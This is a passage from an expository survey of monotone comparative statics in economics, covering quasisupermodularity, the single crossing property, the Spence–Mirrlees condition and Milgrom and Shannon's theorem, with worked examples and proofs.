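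For some infinite lattices a similar stretching works. Li Calzi considers a twice continuously differentiable function f on a closed, bounded box whose first derivatives are all positive. For two of the variables, x and y, the cross-derivative of exp(kf) is

k·exp(kf)·(∂²f/∂x∂y + k·∂f/∂x·∂f/∂y).

The product of the first derivatives has a positive minimum on the box, so a large enough k makes the cross-derivative positive everywhere. The box can be unbounded if the derivatives satisfy suitable bounds. For example, if f = x/y with x ≤ −1 and y between 1/2 and 1, the cross-derivative of f is −1/y², which lies between −4 and −1. The product of the first derivatives is −x/y³, which is at least 1, so k = 4 suffices.

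### What the equivalence means for consumers and for players

A consumer who always strictly prefers more of any good has a strictly increasing utility function, which is quasisupermodular because the join of incomparable x and y is strictly better than y. On a finite set of bundles that forms a lattice, some supermodular utility function therefore represents this consumer's preferences. Chambers and Echenique conclude that purchases alone can't refute supermodularity, because any finite record of choices is consistent either with a supermodular utility function or with no utility function at all. This undermines the old use of supermodularity to define complementary goods, which economists such as Hicks and Samuelson had already rejected because it depended on the numbers chosen to represent utility.

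A relabelling can destroy other useful properties, though. Chambers and Echenique describe a consumer who buys the bundle (1, 2) when the prices of the two goods are 2 and 1.1, and the bundle (2, 1) when they are 2.1 and 1. A supermodular utility function fits these purchases, and so does a concave one, but no utility function with both properties does. At the first prices, (1.5, 1) costs 4.1 and the consumer spent 4.2, so the utility function u must satisfy u(1, 2) > u(1.5, 1). At the second prices, (1.5, 2) costs 5.15 and the consumer spent 5.2, so u(2, 1) > u(1.5, 2). If u is concave, the last half unit of the first good adds no more than the half unit before it. If u is supermodular, the second unit of the second good adds at least as much alongside 2 units of the first good as alongside 1.5. Together these give

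u(1.5, 2) − u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 2) − u(1.5, 1),

and the right side is positive while the left side is negative.

Numbers may also have a meaning that relabelling would change. In Gary Becker's model of the marriage market, which Chambers and Echenique discuss, each couple produces a surplus that the partners can divide. If the surplus is supermodular in their heights, the total over all couples is greatest when the tallest man marries the tallest woman, and so on down. This doesn't follow for every increasing surplus, because relabelling can change which matching has the greatest total.

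The monotone case is of limited interest in games, because a player whose payoff never falls as their own action rises can always choose the highest action, whatever the others do. Most games in this theory involve costly actions, such as effort or advertising, so payoffs rise at first and then fall. In these games, a player's ranking of actions can be quasisupermodular even when no payoff function that represents it is supermodular.

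### A ranking that no numbers make supermodular

Suppose a firm makes three yes-or-no decisions and ranks the eight possible plans from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that the plan 101 says yes to the first and third decisions:

| First two decisions | Third decision 0 | Third decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 01 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 5 |

The plans are the corners of a cube, and one plan is higher than another if it has a yes wherever the other does and at least one more. The firm's ranking of the plans isn't monotone in this order, since changing 000 to 100 makes the firm worse off while changing 001 to 101 makes it better off.

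The ranking is quasisupermodular. There are nine incomparable pairs, six from the faces of the cube and three from its long diagonals other than the one joining 000 to 111. Each pair gives two implications to check, with either plan as x. Since there are no ties, we need only the strict clause. Its premise, that x is better than x∧y, is true only when x = 101, which has rank 8. The plans incomparable to 101 are 010, 110 and 011, and its join with each is 111. The clause therefore requires 111 to be better than all three, and it is, since 111 has rank 5 and they have ranks 4, 1 and 2.

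Now look for numbers p₁ < p₂ < … < p₈ that would make the ranking supermodular when p₁ replaces rank 1, and so on. On the face where the third decision is 0, the meet and join have ranks 7 and 1 and the other two plans have ranks 6 and 4. On the face where the third decision is 1, the meet and join have ranks 3 and 5 and the other two have ranks 8 and 2. Supermodularity requires

p₆ + p₄ ≤ p₇ + p₁ and p₈ + p₂ ≤ p₃ + p₅.

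Adding these gives p₈ + p₆ + p₄ + p₂ ≤ p₇ + p₅ + p₃ + p₁. But p₈ > p₇, p₆ > p₅, p₄ > p₃ and p₂ > p₁, so the left side is larger. No relabelling works, and the same argument rules out values in any ordered abelian group.

Each inequality can hold alone, but the two cannot hold together. The first means that the step from p₁ to p₄ is no larger than the step from p₆ to p₇, which is only part of the step from p₅ to p₈. The second means that the step from p₅ to p₈ is no larger than the step from p₂ to p₃, which is only part of the step from p₁ to p₄. If both held, the steps from p₁ to p₄ and from p₅ to p₈ would each have to be smaller than the other.

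Such a conflict can arise with only two decisions if one of them has more than two options. Milgrom and Shannon's example, which Chambers and Echenique reproduce, is quasisupermodular and has payoffs 1, 2, 2, 1 in the lower row and 3, 4, 5, 3 in the upper row. In a supermodular relabelling, the step from 1 to 2 must be no larger than the step from 3 to 4 (from the first two columns), and the step from 3 to 5 must be no larger than the step from 1 to 2 (from the last two). The step from 3 to 5 would then be no larger than the step from 3 to 4, which is impossible.

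Chambers and Echenique prove that if a ranking on a finite lattice has no supermodular representation, then some supermodular inequalities, possibly with repetitions, have a sum that contradicts the ranking. Quasisupermodularity excludes only the contradictions that arise from a single inequality and two comparisons. The contradiction in the cube takes two inequalities and four comparisons.

The cube also shows why quasisupermodularity can be harder to check. Supermodularity on a cube follows from the inequalities on its six faces, because inequalities add. Quasisupermodularity requires the diagonals as well. Suppose the eight plans have these ranks instead:

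| First two decisions | Third decision 0 | Third decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 01 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 7 |

Both clauses hold on every face. But if the first decision is no, saying yes to the second and third together raises the firm from rank 3 to rank 4. If the first decision is yes, the same change lowers it from rank 8 to rank 7. Checking the faces does not reveal this reversal because each edge of a face changes only one decision.

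### Two weaker conditions

Agliardi (2000), in *A generalization of supermodularity*, introduced *pseudo-supermodularity* for games. Yu's version for any chain requires that if the better of x and y is at least as good as x∧y, then x∨y is at least as good as the worse of x and y. The same must hold when both comparisons are strict. Every quasisupermodular function satisfies this. For example, if x is at least as good as x∧y, then quasisupermodularity implies that x∨y is at least as good as y, and therefore at least as good as the worse of x and y.

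The converse fails for a student whose payoff is 0 for neither activity, 3 for lectures, 1 for problem sets and 2 for both. The better single activity beats doing nothing, and doing both beats the worse one, so the payoffs are pseudo-supermodular. They are not quasisupermodular, because the problem sets raise the payoff from 0 to 1 without lectures but lower it from 3 to 2 with them. The set of maximisers of a pseudo-supermodular function is still a sublattice, by the same proof as before. However, the student's choice need not rise when the options do, since the student does the problem sets if lectures are unavailable but not if they are compulsory. Ruling out such reversals for every pair of ordered sets of options requires quasisupermodularity, but *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that comparing just two sets requires much less.

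LiCalzi and Veinott's *superextremality* weakens quasisupermodularity in a different way. It requires that, for every x and y, at least one of these two inequalities holds:

max{f(x∧y), f(x∨y)} ≥ max{f(x), f(y)} or min{f(x∧y), f(x∨y)} ≥ min{f(x), f(y)}.

Supermodularity holds under every relabelling only if both inequalities hold for every pair, whereas superextremality requires at least one of them for each pair. Equivalently, if x is better than x∧y, then x∨y is at least as good as y, so a gain can disappear but can't become a loss. This condition excludes only the bottom left cell of the first table in this section.

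The student who gets a C for doing neither activity and a B in the other three cases therefore has superextremal grades, but they are neither quasisupermodular nor pseudo-supermodular. Pseudo-supermodularity fails because either activity alone gives a better grade than doing neither, while doing both gives no better grade than the worse activity alone. Conversely, the student's payoffs of 0, 3, 1 and 2 are pseudo-supermodular but not superextremal. So neither weaker condition implies the other.

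Superextremality and quasisupermodularity differ only when payoffs tie, because without ties a gain that doesn't become a loss must remain a gain. With ties, the maximisers of a superextremal function may not form a sublattice, but for any two maximisers, at least one of their meet and join is also a maximiser. In *Subextremal functions and lattice programming*, LiCalzi and Veinott study the mirror-image conditions for minimisation. They identify five classes of functions, each corresponding to a different sense in which the set of minimisers can rise with the set of options.

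## The single crossing property

Quasisupermodularity concerns how the parts of a player's own action fit together. The *single crossing property* concerns how the action fits with something the player doesn't choose, such as the actions of the others. Let x range over a poset of actions and t over a poset of parameter values, and let the payoff f(x, t) lie in a chain. Then f has the single crossing property in (x; t) if, whenever x′ is higher than x and t′ is higher than t,

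- f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′) (the weak clause), and
- f(x′, t) > f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) > f(x, t′) (the strict clause).

So if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one at some value of the parameter t, it remains so at every higher value, and if it is strictly better, it remains strictly better. Together with quasisupermodularity in x, this makes the best actions rise with t, as the next section proves.

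### A gain that changes sign once

When payoffs are numbers, the single crossing property concerns the gain f(x′, t) − f(x, t) from choosing a higher action x′ over a lower action x. As the parameter t rises, the gain can go from negative to positive but never back, so its graph crosses the horizontal axis at most once, and from below. Sarver points out that the graph may also lie on the axis for an interval of parameter values.

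The property applies equally to payoffs that can't be subtracted. In the partners' game with school grades, the gains have these signs:

| Change in own effort | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | no change | better | better |
| from 1 to 2 | worse | no change | better |
| from 0 to 2 | worse | better | better |

No row ever goes from better to worse as the other partner's effort rises, so the grades have the single crossing property.

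The single crossing property in (x; t) lets the curves f(x, ·) and f(x′, ·), the payoffs from two fixed actions plotted against the parameter, cross only once. These are easily confused with f(·, t) and f(·, t′), the payoffs at two fixed parameter values plotted against the action, which may cross many times. Limiting the second pair to one crossing, from below, gives the property in (t; x), which is a different condition.

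The definition has two clauses because of ties. Suppose a partner chooses between efforts 0 and 1, is indifferent when the other partner is idle, and prefers 0 when the other works. The weak clause fails, and the set of best responses goes from {0, 1} to {0}. Now suppose the partner prefers 1 when the other is idle and is indifferent when the other works. The strict clause fails, and the best responses go from {1} to {0, 1}. This isn't a rise in the strong set order either, because 0 is a best response to the busy partner but not to the idle one. The *strict single crossing property* also rules out ties that persist as t rises. It requires that if x′ is at least as good as x at t, it is better at every higher t′.

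### Which steps to check

We can check the single crossing property against each opponent separately, which reduces the number of comparisons in a game with many players and actions. If t lists the actions of finitely many other players, we can go from t to a higher t′ by raising one player's action at a time, and a gain that stays positive at each step is positive at the end.

The single crossing property has to be checked for every pair of the player's own actions, not only neighbouring ones. Suppose efforts 0, 1 and 2 give payoffs 1, 0 and 2 at the low parameter value and 2, 0 and 1 at the high one. Going from 0 to 1 is a loss at both values, and going from 1 to 2 is a gain at both, so the property holds for neighbouring efforts. But going from 0 to 2 is a gain at the low value and a loss at the high one, and the best effort falls from 2 to 0. This can happen because the signs of the two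 smaller gains don't determine the sign of their sum. Increasing differences can be checked on neighbouring efforts, because if both smaller gains rise with the parameter, so does their sum. That check fails in this example, since the gain from 0 to 1 drops from −1 to −2.

The same thing happens when an action has several parts, as in the second cube of the previous section. If someone else makes the first decision, the property holds for the second decision alone and for the third alone, but not for the two together.

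### One relabelling for each parameter value

Every function with increasing differences has the single crossing property, by the same argument that makes every supermodular function quasisupermodular.

The single crossing property does not imply increasing differences. Each inequality in the definition of single crossing compares two payoffs at the same parameter value, so we can apply a strictly increasing transformation φₜ to the payoffs at each t, and let φₜ vary with t, without affecting the property. Such transformations can eliminate increasing differences. Sarver's monopolist used one when dividing profit by the number of customers N.

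This suits games, because players take the others' actions as given and so compare payoffs only within one column of the table.

Payoffs at different parameter values need not even belong to the same chain. Amir and Rietzke mention comparisons between two decision makers with related objectives, such as a monopolist and a social planner, where the parameter t identifies the decision maker. Suppose a company ranks outputs of a vaccine by profit, while a health ministry ranks them by lives saved and uses the company's profit only to break ties. If a larger output never saves fewer lives, then the ministry prefers a larger output whenever the company does. The single crossing property therefore holds, with the company as the low value of t and the ministry as the high one. Checking it requires neither a monetary value for a life nor a comparison of the company's satisfaction with the ministry's.

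### Four payoffs that show the difference

Let a player's payoff u take the following values, with the player's own action listed first:

u(0, 0) = 0, u(1, 0) = 3, u(0, 1) = 1, u(1, 1) = 2.

Action 1 gives a higher payoff than action 0 at both parameter values (3 > 0 at the lower and 2 > 1 at the higher), so the single crossing property holds. Increasing differences fail because the gain from choosing action 1 falls from 3 to 1 as the parameter rises.

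No single strictly increasing relabelling φ gives these payoffs increasing differences, because φ(0) < φ(1) < φ(2) < φ(3) implies that φ(2) − φ(1) is smaller than φ(3) − φ(0). This holds for φ with values in any ordered abelian group. But if we divide the payoffs at parameter value 0 by 3 and leave the others alone, the gain is 1 at both parameter values, so the relabelled payoffs have increasing differences.

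With only two actions, relabelling the payoffs once for each parameter value is always enough to turn the single crossing property into increasing differences. At each t, we can relabel the two payoffs so that the gain from the higher action becomes −1, 0 or 1, matching its original sign. The single crossing property holds exactly when this relabelled gain never falls as t rises.

The four payoffs also show that x and t are not interchangeable in the single crossing property. Yu notes that this differs from increasing differences, whose inequality can be rearranged so that x and t change places. If we treat t as the action and x as the parameter, raising t from 0 to 1 changes the payoff from 0 to 1 at the low value of x and from 3 to 2 at the high value. The gain becomes a loss, so u doesn't have the single crossing property in (t; x).

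The failure is harmless for a player who controls only the first variable. A rise in the others' action helps the player who chooses 0 and hurts the player who chooses 1, but it doesn't affect what the player should choose. The failure matters when two players share one payoff. Suppose u is the profit of a firm whose two managers each choose 0 or 1 to maximize that profit. The first manager always prefers 1. The second prefers 1 if the first chooses 0, and 0 if the first chooses 1, so the second manager's best response falls. If the shared profit had increasing differences, both managers' best responses would rise.

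### Quasisupermodularity in both variables

A stronger condition treats the action and the parameter alike, by requiring f to be quasisupermodular in the pair (x, t). Yu proves that this implies the single crossing property. Take x below x′ and t below t′. The points (x′, t) and (x, t′) have the meet (x, t) and the join (x′, t′), so the weak clause of quasisupermodularity becomes

f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′),

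which is the weak clause of the single crossing property. The strict clauses correspond in the same way. Holding t fixed also shows that f is quasisupermodular in x alone.

Yu's version of the result requires f to be quasisupermodular in (x, t) only when t is restricted to a chain. This is enough because the proof uses only two parameter values, t and t′, which are comparable. Arthur Veinott used this hypothesis in an early theorem on games with complementarities.

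Exchanging the roles of the two points in the proof gives the single crossing property in (t; x). If actions and parameters both form chains, every incomparable pair has the form (x′, t) and (x, t′), so f is quasisupermodular in (x, t) exactly when it has the single crossing property in both (x; t) and (t; x). The payoffs 0, 3, 1 and 2 have the property in only one direction, so they are not quasisupermodular in (x, t). Yu gives another counterexample, in which the actions form a four-point lattice.

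Suppose t ranges over a chain, and let g(x, t) be the pair (t, f(x, t)), with pairs compared in dictionary order. At each fixed t, g ranks actions as f does, but every value of g at a higher t exceeds every value at a lower one. Then g is quasisupermodular in (x, t) if and only if f is quasisupermodular in x and has the single crossing property in (x; t).

One direction follows from Yu's result, since the relabelling affects neither property of f. For the other, take points (x, t) and (y, t′) with t below t′. If f(x, t) ≥ f(x∧y, t), quasisupermodularity in x gives f(x∨y, t) ≥ f(y, t), and the single crossing property then gives f(x∨y, t′) ≥ f(y, t′). The strict version works the same way. If we exchange the two points, both sides of the clause compare a payoff at t′ with one at t, and after the relabelling the payoff at t′ is always larger. So the two conditions on a player's payoff are equivalent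 to one condition on the pair (x, t), once we discard the comparisons between parameter values that the player never makes.

### Optimising over part of an action

A firm may choose both a price and an advertising budget when we want to study only the price. We can let F(x, t) be the firm's payoff at price x with the best budget, and work with F alone. Vives and Vravosinos warn that F may not have the single crossing property even if the original payoff does. In Sarver's earlier example, where a rise in x crowds out y, the payoff has increasing differences between (x, y) and t, which implies the single crossing property. But once we choose x optimally, y = 1/2 is best at t = 1 and y = 1/4 is best at t = 5/2. The higher y is better at the low t and worse at the high t, so the property no longer holds.

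The single crossing property survives maximization over the budget if f is also quasisupermodular in the player's own choices and a best budget always exists. The proof adds one step to Li Calzi's argument for quasisupermodularity. Let x be below x′ and t below t′, let a be the best budget for x′ at t, and let b be the best budget for x at t′. If F(x′, t) ≥ F(x, t), then f(x′, a, t) ≥ f(x, a∧b, t). The added step uses the single crossing property to carry this inequality over to t′. The rest of Li Calzi's argument, applied at t′, then gives F(x′, t′) ≥ F(x, t′). The strict case follows similarly.

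### The Spence–Mirrlees condition

Economists used single crossing conditions long before 1994, in models where a person's type is hidden. The best known comes from Michael Spence's work on education and James Mirrlees's work on taxation. In Spence's model, workers differ in ability θ and choose a level of education e, and employers pay a wage w that depends on e. A worker's payoff U(w, e, θ) rises with the wage.

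With education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis, the *indifference curve* through each point joins the combinations that a worker finds equally good. Its slope, −(∂U/∂e)/(∂U/∂w), is the extra wage per unit that compensates the worker for a small increase in education. The *Spence–Mirrlees condition* requires this slope to fall, or at least not to rise, as ability rises. If two workers' slopes differ, their indifference curves can then cross only once, which is the older meaning of "single crossing".

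Suppose a year of education costs one worker the equivalent of 6 thousand and a more able worker the equivalent of 3 thousand. An offer of 9 thousand more in wages for two more years of education attracts only the more able worker, and an offer of 15 thousand more attracts both. No offer of more education attracts only the less able worker.

The Spence–Mirrlees condition is the single crossing property for the dictionary order on pairs (e, w), with education first. Suppose a less able worker finds (e′, w′) at least as good as (e, w), with e′ > e. Then (e′, w′) lies on or above this worker's indifference curve through (e, w). An abler worker's curve through (e, w) is no steeper anywhere, so it lies on or below the other curve to the right of e, and the abler worker also finds (e′, w′) at least as good. If the two education levels are equal, both workers prefer the higher wage. The argument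 requires smooth payoffs and indifference curves that extend over the whole range of education. Conversely, if the slope rises with ability at some point, two offers near that point violate the property.

As a result, the single crossing property holds whatever wage schedule employers use, because the points on any schedule form a chain in the dictionary order. Spence's model needs this because wages are part of the equilibrium. In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) recall that the property leads to the model's fundamental result, that more able workers get more education in any equilibrium. They object that this assumes a definite wage for each level of education, whereas real workers face a lottery over wages.

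The Spence–Mirrlees condition is ordinal even though it uses derivatives. If we relabel each type's payoffs by a smooth transformation with a positive derivative, that derivative multiplies both marginal utilities in the ratio and cancels. The size of the slope is meaningful because it compares wages with education, not payoffs with each other. If the wage enters additively, as in U = w + g(e, θ), the slope is −∂g/∂e, and the condition reduces to increasing differences of g in e and θ.

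Vives and Vravosinos note that the single crossing property has no characterisation by derivatives for a payoff f(x, t) with no second good to trade against x. Requiring ∂f/∂x to stay positive at higher t whenever it is positive at some x and t checks only small steps in x. Suppose three actions, in increasing order, give payoffs 1, 0, 2 at a low t and 2, 0, 1 at a higher t. A smooth version of these payoffs would meet the requirement, but the best action would fall as t rose.

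### Pricing against a rival

A firm sells a product that costs 1 per unit to make and chooses a price of 2, 3 or 4. It sells more at each price when its rival's price is high:

| Own price | Sales, rival's price low | Profit, rival's price low | Sales, rival's price high | Profit, rival's price high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 21 |

Raising the firm's price from 2 to 3 changes its profit by −2 when the rival's price is low and by +4 when it is high, which is consistent with increasing differences. Raising the firm's price from 3 to 4 changes its profit by −2 when the rival's price is low and by −3 when it is high, so increasing differences fail. The firm sells more when the rival's price is high, so it loses more from a price change in the wrong direction.

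The single crossing property still holds. Against the low price, every increase in the firm's own price lowers its payoff, so neither clause requires anything. The firm's best price rises from 2 to 3.

The logarithm of profit does have increasing differences, which means that the ratios of profits rise. Going from 2 to 3 multiplies profit by 0.8 against the low price and by 1.2 against the high one. Going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by 0.75 and by 0.875. A positive function f on a lattice is *log-supermodular* if its logarithm is supermodular, or equivalently if

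f(x)·f(y) ≤ f(x∧y)·f(x∨y)

for all x and y. For the two steps here, the inequality reads 8 × 20 ≤ 10 × 24 and 6 × 24 ≤ 8 × 21.

Neither supermodularity nor log-supermodularity implies the other. The profits in the table are log-supermodular but not supermodular. Payoffs are supermodular but not log-supermodular if raising an action changes the payoff from 1 to 2 at the low parameter value and from 3 to 5 at the high one. The gain rises from 1 to 2, but the ratio of the new payoff to the old falls from 2 to 5/3.

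Taking logarithms is useful in pricing because profit is the margin times sales, and the margin doesn't depend on the rival's price. Comparing profit ratios therefore only requires comparing sales ratios. When the firm raises its price from 2 to 3, it keeps 40% of its sales if the rival's price is low and 60% if it is high. When it raises its price from 3 to 4, it keeps 50% and about 58%. These percentages don't depend on costs, so profit is log-supermodular at any unit cost below the lowest price. At a unit cost of 1.8, the profits from prices 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4.8 and 4.4 against the low price and 4, 14.4 and 15.4 against the high one, so the best price rises from 3 to 4.

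A modeller who doesn't know the firm's unit cost can't assume much less than that the firm keeps at least as large a share of its sales after a price increase when its rival's price is higher. Suppose instead that the firm, by raising its price from 3 to 4, kept 50% of its sales when the rival's price was low and only 40% when it was high. At a unit cost of 2.2, the increase would raise the margin from 0.8 to 1.8, so it would be profitable if the firm kept more than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of its sales. The firm would therefore raise its price when the rival's price was low but not when it was high, which violates the single crossing property.

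Price competition between sellers of different products is a standard case of strategic complementarity, but Vives and Vravosinos caution that not all such games are supermodular. When each firm sells several products and customers choose according to the logit model, profits are neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in a firm's own prices, but firms still raise their prices when their rivals do. The survey also cites Amiti and colleagues, who found strong complementarities in pricing among large Belgian manufacturers and none among small ones.

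### Single crossing without an order on actions

Kartik and colleagues define a related condition that doesn't require an order on actions. A function f(x, θ) has *single-crossing differences* if, for every two actions x and x′, the sign of f(x, θ) − f(x′, θ) either never falls or never rises as θ increases. If the actions form a chain, this condition is weaker than Milgrom and Shannon's because the difference may cross zero in either direction. If the actions are only partially ordered, neither condition implies the other, because single-crossing differences allow either direction but also restrict incomparable pairs, which Milgrom and Shannon's condition leaves unrestricted.

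Suppose commuters differ in their distance from work and rank walking, taking the bus and taking the train. As the distance grows, the ranking changes from walk–bus–train to bus–walk–train, then to bus–train–walk, and finally to train–bus–walk. Each pair of options switches order once, so the rankings have single-crossing differences. These changes suggest the order walk, bus, train, in which choices rise with distance, so the order need not be assumed in advance.

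Kartik and colleagues prove in general that, if no two options tie for every θ, f has single-crossing differences if and only if some order on the options makes the best choices from every set of options rise with θ in the strong set order. They also link the condition to *interval choice*, in which the types who choose a given option have no gaps between them. For example, if near and distant commuters walked while those in between took the bus, no order on the two options would make choices rise with distance. *Convex Choice* (2024) develops a similar idea for types described by several numbers, where the types who make the same choice should form a convex set.

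For a single decision maker, it makes sense to choose the order on options after seeing the preferences. In a game, each player's actions are also the parameter for the other players, so the orders can't be chosen separately. In the earlier example, three players in a ring each want to do the opposite of the neighbour on the left. Each player's payoffs have single-crossing differences, and reversing the order on a player's two actions makes that player's best response rise. But the reversal also switches the response of the neighbour on the right between rising and falling. All three responses start out falling, and each reversal switches two of them. The number of falling responses therefore stays odd, so no choice of orders makes all three rise.

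## Why the two conditions make optimal choices rise

A player's best choice can change because the parameter changes or because different actions become available. The main theorem of *Monotone Comparative Statics*, which Milgrom and Shannon number Theorem 4, covers both kinds of change. Let the actions x form a lattice and the parameter values t a poset, and let the payoffs f(x, t) lie in a chain. The *constraint set* S contains the actions available to the player, and M(S, t) is the set of best actions in S when the parameter is t. Then

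M(S, t) is below M(S′, t′) whenever t ≤ t′ and S is below S′

if and only if f is quasisupermodular in x and has the single crossing property in (x; t). "Below" refers to the strong set order, both for the constraint sets and for the sets of best actions.

If the available actions stay the same, then S = S′, and S must be a sublattice because only sublattices are below themselves. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a best action exists. If there is none, M(S, t) is empty, and the empty set is trivially both below and above every other set. Milgrom and Shannon's payoffs are real numbers, but the proof works for payoffs in any chain, which is the setting Kukushkin uses.

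### A proof that only compares

Let x be a best action in S at t, and let y be a best action in S′ at t′. Since S is below S′, x∧y is in S and x∨y is in S′. We need to show that x∨y is a best action in S′ at t′ and that x∧y is a best action in S at t. The table, following Sarver, shows Topkis's argument beside the ordinal one.

| Reason | Topkis's gains | Why x∨y is best | Why x∧y is best |
|---|---|---|---|
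| x is best in S at t | 0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x∧y, t) | f(x, t) ≥ f(x∧y, t) | If not, f(x, t) > f(x∧y, t) |
| (Quasi)supermodularity | ≤ f(x∨y, t) − f(y, t) | so f(x∨y, t) ≥ f(y, t) | so f(x∨y, t) > f(y, t) |
| Increasing differences or single crossing | ≤ f(x∨y, t′) − f(y, t′) | so f(x∨y, t′) ≥ f(y, t′) | so f(x∨y, t′) > f(y, t′) |
| y is best in S′ at t′ | ≤ 0 | so x∨y is also best | which is impossible |

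Topkis's chain of inequalities starts and ends at zero, so every gain in it is zero and both results follow. Ordinal payoffs don't give the sizes of gains, so the ordinal argument goes through the same steps twice, once with "at least as good" and once with "better". The comparisons in the last two columns are always between a higher and a lower action at a single parameter value, never between x and y or between payoffs at t and t′.

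The weak clauses of the two conditions put the join in the higher set, and the strict clauses put the meet in the lower set. Che and colleagues prove that each pair of clauses is necessary and sufficient for its half of the conclusion. The proof that the greatest optimal choice rises uses only the join, so a modeller who needs only that result can drop the strict clauses.

Che and colleagues also extend the theorem to some posets that aren't lattices by replacing the join with the set of minimal upper bounds and the meet with the set of maximal lower bounds. In their six-point example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have two minimal upper bounds, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and quasisupermodularity must hold with either one in place of the join. The conclusion becomes that at least one minimal upper bound of x and y is a best action in the higher set, and at least one maximal lower bound is a best action in the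 lower set.

### The short run and the long run

Suppose a firm can change its labour at once but its machinery only later. Its payoff is quasisupermodular in labour and machinery and has the single crossing property between this pair and t. When t rises, the theorem implies that labour rises immediately, with machinery fixed. In the long run machinery rises too, and labour then rises again because quasisupermodularity in the pair implies the single crossing property in labour with machinery as the parameter. The long-run response is therefore at least as large as the short-run one. (If there are ties, this holds for the greatest best choices.) Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, and Sarver presents it as an application of the theorem.

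The principle can fail without these assumptions. Sarver takes an example from Milgrom and Roberts in which a firm can produce one unit of output with two workers, or with one worker and one machine. Output sells for 2 and a machine rents for 0.6. At a wage of 0.5, the firm earns 1 with two workers and 0.9 with the machine, so it hires two workers. If the wage rises to 1.2, hiring two workers would lose money and the firm has no machine yet, so it hires nobody. Later it rents the machine, hires one worker and earns 0.2. Labour falls from 2 to 0 and then recovers to 1, because the machine would replace a worker at the low wage but makes hiring one worthwhile at the high wage.

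### Two-element constraint sets

We prove the "only if" half of the theorem by assuming that best choices rise for every pair of ordered constraint sets, then applying that assumption to very small sets.

For quasisupermodularity, fix t and take any x and y. The set {x∧y, x} is below {y, x∨y} in the strong set order. For the student who chooses between lectures and problem sets, the first set could be the options when lectures are unavailable, and the second the options when they are compulsory.

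- Suppose x is at least as good as x∧y, so x is a best choice from the lower set. If y were the only best choice from the higher set, the join of x and y would be missing from the best choices there. So x∨y is at least as good as y, which is the weak clause.
- Suppose x is better than x∧y, so x is the only best choice from the lower set. If y were a best choice from the higher set, the meet of x and y would have to be a best choice from the lower set, but it isn't. So x∨y is better than y, which is the strict clause.

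To see that rising optimal choices require the single crossing property, take an action x, a higher action x′, and the constraint set {x, x′} at both t and a higher t′. This set is a chain, so it is below itself in the strong set order. If x′ is at least as good as x at t, it must also be a best choice at t′. If x′ is strictly better than x at t, then x can't be a best choice at t′. If it were, x would also have to be a best choice at t, because it is the meet of the two actions.

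The two conditions are thus little more than the requirement that optimal choices rise, applied to choices between two options. How much their necessity matters depends on whether a player could really face all these choices.

### One fixed strategy set

In most games a player has the same set of strategies whatever the others do, so neither condition is necessary for best responses to rise. A player who always finds effort 2 best may prefer effort 1 to effort 0 when others are idle, and 0 to 1 when others work. The single crossing property then fails, yet the best response never changes. A student whose payoffs are 0 for neither activity, 3 for lectures alone, 1 for problem sets alone and 2 for both always chooses lectures alone, although these payoffs aren't quasisupermodular.

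Kukushkin splits Milgrom and Shannon's theorem into two claims. First, for a fixed ranking of actions, best choices rise with the constraint set if and only if the ranking is quasisupermodular. Second, for a quasisupermodular ranking that depends on a parameter, best choices from every sublattice rise with the parameter if and only if the single crossing property holds. In a game with fixed strategy sets, only the parameter changes, so the theorem does not show that quasisupermodularity is necessary there.

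Kukushkin then finds a different sense in which it is necessary, using comparisons between rankings. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2019) defines such a comparison without using payoffs. One ranking *single-crossing dominates* another if it ranks a higher action at least as high as a lower one whenever the other ranking does, and strictly higher whenever the other ranking does. The single crossing property means that the ranking at a higher t single-crossing dominates the ranking at a lower t.

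Kukushkin proves that a ranking is quasisupermodular if and only if, on every sublattice, its best choices are below those of every ranking that dominates it and above those of every ranking it dominates. So quasisupermodularity is necessary to guarantee that optimal choices rise when we know the player's ranking of actions at one parameter value and know only that the other rankings satisfy the single crossing property.

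The student with payoffs 0, 3, 1 and 2 shows what can go wrong. Let these be the payoffs at the high parameter value, and let the payoffs at the low value be as follows:

| Parameter | Neither | Lectures only | Problem sets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

At the low value, the only gain from doing more comes from adding problem sets to nothing, and this is still a gain at the high value, so the single crossing property holds. But the best choice goes from problem sets only to lectures only, which are incomparable. This could not happen if either row were quasisupermodular. Kukushkin has a similar example in which even increasing differences hold strictly.

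If the parameter rises from the student's high row to a still higher value, the best choice rises or stays the same, because the high row is pseudo-supermodular in Agliardi's sense. Any ranking that dominates the high row must also prefer both activities to problem sets alone, and lectures alone to nothing, so its best choice is either lectures alone or both. Kukushkin shows that Agliardi's condition is exactly what we need for best choices to rise when a ranking changes to one that dominates it, but the condition doesn't guarantee this when the change goes the other way.

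### Asking that some or all selections rise

A *selection* picks one best action for each parameter value or constraint set. Even if the sets of best actions rise in the strong set order, a selection may fall. The partner with a fixed salary, who is indifferent among all efforts, might choose effort 2 when the other partner is idle and effort 0 when the other works.

Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) considers two alternatives to the strong set order. The weak version guarantees that at least one selection rises, which is enough if there is only one best action. The strong version rules out any selection that falls. The necessary and sufficient conditions for each are different variants of quasisupermodularity and the single crossing property.

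Kukushkin's results give the conditions explicitly when the ranking is fixed and the constraint set varies over finite sublattices:

| What must rise | Condition for all incomparable x and y |
|---|---|
| At least one selection | If x is better than x∧y, then x∨y is at least as good as y |
| The set of best actions, in the strong set order | Both clauses of quasisupermodularity |
| Every selection | If x is at least as good as x∧y, then x∨y is better than y |

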